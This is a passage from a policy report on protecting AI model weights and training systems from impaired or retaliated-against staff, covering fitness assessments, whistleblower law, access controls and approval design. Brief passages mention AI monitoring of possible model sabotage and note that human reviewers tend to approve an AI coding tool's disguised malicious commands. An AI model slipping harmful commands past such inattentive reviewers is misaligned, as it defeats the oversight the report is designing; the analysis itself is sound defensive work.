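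Before Maya takes the first dose, an access administrator pauses her permission to copy model weights and to approve other people's requests. Another custodian takes over Tuesday's job. Maya keeps access to her email and documents and continues the rest of her work. She receives a short written notice that lists the paused permissions, gives the date of her assessment, and confirms that her pay, share vesting and claim to the role are unchanged.

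When the physician sees her on Wednesday, he has a written list of a custodian's tasks. He asks about drowsiness, pain and sleep, and when she takes the medicine. He may tell the company only whether she is "fit", "fit with limits" or "not fit", with any limits and a review date. He chooses "fit with limits". She may work on the weights if a second custodian is present, she should not be on call overnight, and he will see her again in two weeks.

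At the review, her dose is steady, the morning drowsiness has gone, and she is sleeping better because she is in less pain. The physician reports that she is fit, and the administrator restores her permissions the same day.

| Step | Duty lead learns | Access administrator learns | Physician learns | Team learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | She is not fit to work on the weights alone | Nothing yet | The medicine, the dose and the reason for it | Nothing |
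| Narrowed access | Which tasks need cover | Which permissions to pause | Which tasks she has stopped doing | Who is doing Tuesday's job |
| Assessment | "Fit with limits", the limits and the review date | Which permissions to change | Her symptoms and relevant history | The new rota |
| Restoration | "Fit" | Which permissions to restore | How she has responded to the medicine | The usual rota |

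The insider-threat team does not appear in the table because nothing has happened that it needs to investigate.

If the physician had found her unfit, she would have stayed off the listed tasks and either done other work or taken sick leave, with another review date. A named person in human resources should be responsible for making sure each review happens. If the clinic cancels the appointment, that person should find another within a few days, so that a temporary removal does not become permanent through neglect.

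A manager who receives only two or three words from the physician cannot check the physician's reasoning. He can still tell the physician what he has observed at work, and either he or Maya can ask for a second doctor's opinion. Seeing the diagnosis would help him little because he is not qualified to interpret it.

Maya's five fellow custodians may still guess that she is ill. They will have less reason to think so if the company also pauses custodians' permissions in ordinary circumstances, such as holidays, job rotation and long shifts.

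### Fitness examinations as retaliation

An employer can also use the same procedure to punish a critic. Karlene Petitt, a Delta Air Lines pilot with a doctorate in aviation safety, wrote a 43-page report on alleged safety problems at the airline. Gates (2022) recounts in *Delta ‘weaponized’ mental health rules against a pilot. She fought back* that Delta grounded her in March 2016. On Christmas Eve, after 35 years of flying commercial jets, she received a letter saying that a doctor assigned by the company considered her mentally unfit to fly.

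The doctor had diagnosed Petitt with bipolar disorder. AVweb's *Tribunal Rules Delta ‘Retaliated’ Against Pilot For Safety Report* reports that the diagnosis was rejected in two later examinations, but that Delta had already passed it to the FAA. The doctor later lost his licence over his part in another pilot's disqualification. According to the Star Tribune's *Labor Dept. judge rules Delta retaliated against whistleblower pilot* (2020), Petitt returned to flying nearly two years after Delta put her on paid leave. A retaliatory referral can evidently do harm even when pay is guaranteed.

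In the Department of Labor's *Decision and Order Granting Relief* (2020), a judge ruled for Petitt under a law that protects airline whistleblowers. Travel Industry Today's *Pilot Raises Safety Issues Gets Sent for Psych Evaluation* reports that the judge found executives had steered a human-resources procedure towards a psychiatric examination. One of them, Stephen Dickson, had since become head of the FAA. Dickson had said he was not deeply involved, but the watchdog group POGO noted that he confirmed in his deposition that he made the final decision to refer her for the examination.

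The judge had required Delta to email his ruling to certain employees, and a review board sent the case back to him in March 2022, according to a later order from the Department of Labor (2022). That October, Claims Journal (2022) reported a confidential settlement, which Petitt's lawyers called consistent with the $500,000 in the original ruling.

One airline case cannot show how common such referrals are, and searches found no similar ruling against an AI developer. The US military has had the same problem, and in 1992 Congress restricted commanders' power to refer service members for mental health evaluations after complaints that some had used it against whistleblowers.

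Several safeguards would have made Petitt's referral harder to misuse:

- The person who approves a referral should not be someone the employee has criticised, or anyone who reports to that person.
- The referral should describe dated observations of her work. A long or angry memo about safety is not evidence of impairment.
- She should see the referral and be able to add her own account before the doctor reads it.
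- If the doctor finds her unfit and she disagrees, a second doctor, whom the company did not choose, should examine her before the finding goes any further.

The Human Reliability Program uses a similar idea for drug and alcohol tests based on suspicion. At least two officials must agree that the test is appropriate, and one of them must be in the person's direct chain of supervision or on the medical staff. This offers some protection against a single hostile manager, but less if the other official reports to that manager.

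Staff who have raised safety concerns can also be impaired, so a developer cannot exempt them all from removal or assessment. If an engineer who recently complained about a model cannot stay awake at the console, the duty lead should be able to take the task away from her that night based on what he has seen. Someone independent should later decide whether to send her to a doctor. She should keep access to the channel for safety complaints throughout, and the company should preserve any records she has cited.

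The law offers AI staff less protection than it gave Petitt. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that there is no single federal whistleblower law, and that private-sector protections usually depend on the type of wrongdoing. It reports that California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only if they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who is eligible for protection.

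Other states have taken smaller steps. Connecticut has adopted whistleblower protections and rules on internal risk reporting, according to Tam's *United States*. New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, but it does not stop employers from requiring people who use it to see a psychiatrist (Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes the portal).

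A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported in November that the bill was still pending, after its sponsor tried to fast-track it in September. Sayidali and colleagues favour the bill because it would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger even where nobody has broken the law. Exhaustion is not illegal, so this could matter to an engineer who reports that an exhausted executive keeps approving tests with safeguards off.

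Even under a good statute, an employer's motive can be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. A fitness referral could be even harder to challenge, because an employer can present it as concern for the employee.

Existing protections can also lapse. Part 708, a separate Department of Energy rule, protects contractors' employees from retaliation. The department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a direct final rule from May 2026, would have made Part 708 expire after one year unless extended, and the Human Reliability Program after five. The department withdrew it on 9 July after objections, but an identical proposal remained pending, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based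 Regulating* (2026).

### Assessing executives

An executive who can override security controls may also be able to dismiss the doctor who assesses her. The Human Reliability Program partly addresses this risk by dividing control over who the assessors are. The medical director at each site nominates the physician and psychologist, the site manager approves them, and a headquarters office must agree, so a site manager cannot appoint a friendly doctor without the others' support. Headquarters also approves the psychological tests. The assessors must report certain problems of their own, including treatment for alcohol or drug dependency.

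At an AI developer, the board would be the equivalent of headquarters. A committee of directors with no management jobs could hire an outside physician for a fixed term, and only the committee could end the contract early. The physician would give the committee's chair one of the same three answers used for any other custodian, and would assess only fitness to use listed permissions. An executive who has just been prescribed a sedating drug might be found "fit with limits", which could mean that she can't grant emergency exceptions alone for two weeks but continues to run the company. Keeping her permissions separate from her position should make both her and the board less reluctant to act.

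Some boards are too weak to enforce a medical assessment or temporary removal of a company's leader. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, then reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dispute showed how little a board's formal authority can count for against a popular leader, although it was not about fitness for duty. A founder who controls most of the votes could replace the directors. An outside physician cannot make up for a weak board, but a contract requiring her to tell every director if someone obstructs an assessment would make the obstruction harder to hide.

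Directors also see executives too rarely to notice short-term impairment. The committee would depend on reports from custodians and security staff, who need a way to reach it without going through management. Directors could also use a medical referral to remove a chief executive they want gone, so chief executives should have the same protections as junior engineers, including dated observations and a second opinion.

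Outside auditors could check whether these arrangements exist. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The requirement concerns AI safety, not executives' health, but a developer could also ask its auditors to confirm that the committee has appointed a physician and that no executive can dismiss her. The auditors could do this without seeing any medical records.

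## Access controls that limit harm from an impaired employee

Access controls can limit harm even when nobody has noticed that an employee is impaired, whereas supervisors, tests and doctors can help only after somebody has noticed a problem. If an engineer types a command that her account has no permission to run, the command fails whether she is exhausted, drunk, feverish or well. The company needs no medical information for this, so it avoids most of the legal difficulty of questioning and testing employees.

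Like the personnel rules, developers' published access controls are mostly designed to prevent theft. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 still excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats the company's protections are meant to stop. That category includes anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access, so it covers every weight custodian, however loyal. But controls that a determined custodian could bypass may still prevent a tired custodian's mistakes, because she isn't trying to bypass them.

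### Controls on model weights

Least privilege means that each person holds only the permissions their current work needs, so old rights end when someone changes jobs. Anthropic proposed a stricter version in 2023, in which nobody has persistent access to critical systems and staff must ask a coworker for time-limited access, giving a business reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, since the Hugging Face break-in, the company has reduced standing privileges, which people hold whether or not they are using them.

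Just-in-time access applies the same idea by limiting how long a permission lasts. Under the system that Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. By February 2026 Anthropic also required privileged cloud accounts to authenticate again every hour. The hourly check confirms that an employee still has her credentials and ends her session if she has fallen asleep, but it doesn't test her judgement.

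Suppose a custodian needs the weights for three one-hour jobs a week. Replacing her standing access with just-in-time access would cut the hours in which she could expose them by mistake from 168 a week to three, or by about 98%. The risk would fall by less, because she is most likely to make a mistake while doing the job, when she still has access.

Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation choose which commands need two-person authorisation, with emphasis on operations involving protected models and their encryption keys. They suggest enforcing it with approval software or by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person's half works alone. The split secret is probably harder to skip under pressure, because an administrator, who may be as tired as the person making the request, might be able to switch off the approval software for a night.

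The SL5 draft's main protection for stored weights is the Weight Enclave, an isolated network in a single building that holds only the weights and the software that needs them. Training happens inside it, but staff may not write or try out code there. Every program must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it enters. An engineer therefore couldn't paste in a clean-up script at 4 a.m., although she could still run an approved deletion tool on the wrong folder.

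Developers have made partial progress towards this. OpenAI announced isolated test environments and stronger encryption for weights in August 2026, and its safety overview in September added encrypted checkpoints. A stolen encrypted checkpoint is useless without its key, but deleting the only key makes the checkpoint permanently unusable to the developer. Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

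The control most specific to model weights is a limit on outbound data. Because weight files are large, Anthropic expects that a low enough limit would make it very difficult to copy them out before somebody notices. The SL5 draft calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if every alarm fails.

If outbound transfers were capped at one megabyte per second, copying out a two-terabyte set of weights would take about 23 days. If a feverish engineer silenced the alert and nobody looked again for eight hours, a thief could copy 29 gigabytes in that time, or about 1.4% of the file. The transfer rate and file size are assumptions, and the draft does not set an actual limit.

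The draft requires larger transfers between enclaves to use encrypted physical media. An employee who approves a transfer carelessly could still release a disk holding the complete weights, so a developer should schedule these approvals for normal working hours.

### Controls on training infrastructure

A limit on outbound data does very little to prevent a mistaken training change. Suppose an engineer means to set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to 0.0001 but types 0.001. The mistake may ruin the run by morning, and the limit would not block it because the change sends only a few bytes, and sends them inwards.

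Reporting rules can also fail to cover such mistakes. Anthropic (2026) proposes a definition of a critical safety incident that includes the theft of weights and their "deliberate, malicious" modification. The engineer's mistake would not meet that part of the definition, so a reporting law with the same wording might produce little data on honest mistakes.

The SL5 draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare and leaves much of ordinary change control to existing government baselines. It sets no specific rules for staged changes, delays before deletion, or rollback of training runs. We found no public document in which an AI developer describes its own rules on delays or rehearsed rollback. The examples below apply common engineering practice to impairment, and their numbers are illustrative.

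A staged change reaches a small part of the system first. An administrator can install new storage software on 1% of the machines, wait an hour, and continue only if nothing breaks. A training run is harder to divide because its machines work on the same model. An engineer could instead test a new setting, such as a learning rate, on a short copy of the run started from a recent checkpoint. If the wrong learning rate made the copy unstable, the real run would be unaffected.

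Automatic tests can catch other mistakes at this stage. Anthropic tests rules that must always hold, for instance that two machines which should not exchange network traffic cannot do so. An older OpenAI post describes automatically enforcing the expected configuration at every infrastructure change, usually several times a day.

Some commands need a delay because nobody can reverse them. A deletion command could hide a checkpoint for 72 hours before erasing it, and let anyone on the team cancel the deletion in the meantime. The delay should be long enough for an impaired engineer to sleep and for another shift to read the list of pending deletions. A ten-second "Are you sure?" box gives her no time to recover, and she will probably click through it.

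Rollback works only if a good checkpoint still exists. Suppose the system saves a checkpoint every two hours and keeps the latest ten, which covers about 20 hours. If somebody notices a mistake after 30 hours, every saved checkpoint contains it. Also keeping one checkpoint a day for two weeks would solve this but use more storage. The team should also practise restoring a run, because otherwise it may learn during an outage that its backups don't work.

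When someone other than the author must approve each change, nobody can put their own change into use alone. OpenAI required several people to approve code before it could be added to the version its systems run. NIST's control for system changes, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, calls for two people with the skills to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved, which rules out choosing an approver only because they are available. Anthropic gives designated teams ownership of critical parts of its code, which should make a qualified reviewer easier to find.

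All these controls need an exception for emergencies. NIST's text in the SL5 draft tells organisations to consider the risks of two-person authorisation when public safety requires an immediate response. One solution is to let one person act alone only to make the system safer. An on-call engineer could stop a run, disconnect a machine or suspend an account alone, but copying weights, erasing checkpoints and opening outside connections would still need two people. Stopping a run by mistake would lose the work since the last checkpoint, which is expensive but recoverable.

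OpenAI uses a similar default for the most serious alerts about its models' behaviour. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A tired team therefore doesn't have to reach the right diagnosis at 3 a.m., as long as it admits that it is unsure.

Someone who was not on the shift should review each use of emergency access on the next working day. Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties* gives NIST's advice that security staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions, and the same separation makes sense here. If one team uses emergency access 20 times in a month, the reviewer should check whether each use was justified and whether the team has enough staff.

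### Theft, error and poor approval

The table sorts the controls by the harm they prevent. "Error" means the person doing the task made a mistake, and "poor approval" means an approver accepted a request they should have refused. The ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Control | Theft | Error | Poor approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Strong | Some | Little |
| Just-in-time access | Strong | Some | Little |
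| Two-person authorisation | Strong | Some, if the approver looks closely | Little, since it relies on the approval |
| Isolated storage with signed code | Strong | Some | Some |
| Limit on outbound data | Strong | Little | Some, if the request was to send weights over the network |
| Staged changes and automatic tests | Little | Strong | Strong |
| Delay before deletion | Little | Strong | Strong |
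| Tested rollback | None, because nobody can recall a copy | Strong | Strong, for training changes |

The first five controls, which get the most attention in the public documents, work best against theft. The last three are better suited to an impaired administrator because they are designed for cases where a bad command gets through.

### When both people are impaired

Two-person authorisation works best when the two people are unlikely to be impaired at the same time. If each is impaired 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are impaired 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time.

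People on the same team share deadlines, alarms and sometimes infections, so independence is a generous assumption. If p is each person's chance of being impaired and r is the correlation between them, the chance that both are impaired is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two people each have a 5% chance of being impaired, and a shared sprint creates a correlation of 0.3, the probability that both are impaired is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.01675, or about 1.7%. That is nearly seven times the 0.25% probability if their impairments were independent. When the first person is impaired, the second is too about one time in three, instead of one in 20.

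A correlation of 0.3 between two approvers' impairment would arise if the team sprinted for about eight weeks a year, with each person independently impaired a third of the time during sprints and never otherwise. Both people would then be impaired in about 11% of authorisations during those weeks. That rate is well above the yearly average, and sprints are probably when the team handles many of its most consequential requests.

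Adding a third approver from the same team helps less than choosing a second one who is independent of the first. On the same assumptions, all three people would be impaired in about 0.56% of authorisations, more than twice the rate for two independent people. A developer should therefore choose approvers from different shifts, and preferably from teams with different deadlines, because engineers on different shifts are not independent if they have both spent a fortnight preparing the same launch.

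The 5% and 0.3 figures are assumed because no measurements from an AI developer were found. Whatever the exact values, any positive correlation raises the chance that both people are impaired. When impairment is rare, even a modest correlation can add more to that chance than p², the probability if the impairments were independent.

### Whether second checkers catch mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that an unimpaired approver is a good one, which is optimistic. The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's account of how its staff supervise Claude Code, a tool that writes code and runs commands on their computers. The tool usually asks the user to review any command they have not already allowed. Anthropic judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because nearly all reviews find nothing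 malicious, so people stop being careful. Most users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically.

This is one company's assessment of its own staff, and it includes no count of missed errors. Reviewing an AI tool's command also differs from approving a colleague's request for the weights, which is rarer and more obviously serious. Anthropic did not blame time pressure, although a deadline would presumably make people click even faster. Anthropic's explanation fits the sleep experiments, in which lost sleep particularly impaired people's ability to watch for rare events. An approver who sees one bad request in a thousand has much the same task.

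The next table shows how much the approver's attention matters. It assumes that an impaired engineer has submitted a faulty request, that an impaired approver catches nothing, and that the chances of impairment are the same as before.

| Faults a rested approver catches | Chance the fault passes, approver from another team | Chance the fault passes, approver from the same sprint |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 34% |
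| 90% | 15% | 40% |
| 50% | 53% | 67% |

If even rested approvers catch only half the faults, at least half will get through whichever team the approver comes from. The developer would then gain more from improving how approvers check changes than from adjusting the rota.

Hospitals, airlines and software companies have used second checks for much longer than AI developers have, and a developer should examine their error rates before relying on a second approver. It should also measure its own error rate. The security team could submit harmless but faulty requests, such as one that names the wrong folder, and count how many the approvers stop. If they stop 18 out of 40, the check is missing more than half of the planted errors. Managers should use the result to redesign the approval form, not to punish individuals, because punishment would teach people to spot tests.

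The approval form could also make inattention harder by requiring the approver to type the name of the run that a command will affect before seeing what the requester typed. This takes perhaps 20 seconds and would catch some mistakes that a glance would miss. It would be tiresome for routine requests, so it belongs only on the few commands that can do lasting damage.

Software can provide a check that isn't affected by fatigue. Anthropic has a Claude model review proposed code changes for common errors and for mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effect. An exhausted engineer might create such a mismatch by writing that a change deletes a test folder when the code deletes the live one.

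In pilot tests, a separate AI supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial attack scenarios. Those tests concerned sabotage by an AI model, so they don't show how many honest human mistakes it would catch. The supervisor also produced around 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries but only about 20 full transcripts.

Some automatic checks designed to detect attacks have also caught accidental faults. Anthropic added cryptographic signatures to internal traffic carrying model output, partly to detect tampering, and they have caught one rare, harmless glitch.

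### Narrowing access without revealing a health reason

Pausing an employee's permissions reveals less about her health if the company also often pauses permissions for ordinary reasons. We found no public document describing a developer that does this to protect health privacy, but some existing security practices would have that effect.

Routine rotation can make it harder for colleagues to infer that a custodian is off the approval list for health reasons. NIST recommends rotating two-person duties to make collusion harder. Suppose each custodian is off the list one week in three by rotation, and off it for health reasons in 2% of the remaining weeks. If colleagues see that a custodian is off the list, there is only about a 4% chance that health is the reason. Rotation doesn't hide the reason if colleagues know she was due to be on the list that week, so the company could publish the rota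 only a day ahead or let custodians swap weeks without explanation.

Access that expires for everyone draws even less attention to an impaired employee. Under Anthropic's system, permission to use the weights expires no matter who holds it. A custodian who is unfit one day doesn't request access that day, so nobody has to revoke it, and the log doesn't distinguish her from a colleague who was busy with other work. But expiry does not stop her from requesting access when she wrongly believes she is fit.

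A no-questions stand-down covers the days when she has already agreed to do a task. She presses a button that suspends her own permissions, and the system offers the task to the next qualified person. Several details would make this safer:

- The system uses the same status, "unavailable", for stand-downs, holidays and rotation.
- A stand-down lasts a fixed period, such as 24 hours, and she cannot end it early. Someone short of sleep may feel recovered long before she is.
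- Everyone takes at least one stand-down a month, whether or not they need it. This also tests whether the team can cope without any particular person.
- Her pay and on-call bonus stay the same.

Frequent stand-downs could still reveal something about an employee, so team leads should not receive monthly totals by name. The stand-down is meant for a bad night or a migraine, for which a formal assessment would be excessive. It relies on employees noticing their own impairment, and it cannot replace the medical process that a longer problem needs, as with the custodian who started a sedating medicine.

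### Costs in speed, staffing and emergency response

OpenAI reported in August 2026 that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of its workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Anthropic built its isolated prototypes partly to test how much such an environment reduces productivity, but its October update included no figures. Both companies were defending against theft or against their own models, so their experience does not show how burdensome it would be to guard against fatigue. Delayed deletion and longer checkpoint retention would be far less burdensome.

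Reviewing 20 approval requests a day at ten minutes each would take skilled staff more than three hours. If busy reviewers rush, the company still bears most of the delay but loses much of the protection. Requiring two-person authorisation only for a short list of dangerous commands would keep requests few enough for people to read.

Approvers from different shifts also need the right skills, and rotation makes the shortage of qualified people worse. If a company has six custodians and a third of them are off the list at any time, four are left to cover nights, holidays and illness. An office in another time zone could supply a rested approver at 3 a.m., but the SL5 draft requires every place with access to the protected network to be a secure facility, so the approver could not work from home.

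Extra controls can also cause errors. In a discussion of using varied technologies, reproduced in the SL5 draft, NIST warns that added complexity could lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations. Staff who find a control too slow will look for a way round it. In May 2025 Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among its continuing security work, while OpenAI called some exceptions vital to research in an older post. Someone who grants an exception at midnight is relying on the same tired judgement that the control was meant to protect against, so exceptions should expire within a day and need a fresh approval from somebody else.

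Access controls can be dangerous in an emergency if nobody available has permission to take a safe action. A developer can test for this in a drill by telling the team that one of the two approvers is ill and the other isn't answering the phone, then timing how long the team takes to stop a run.
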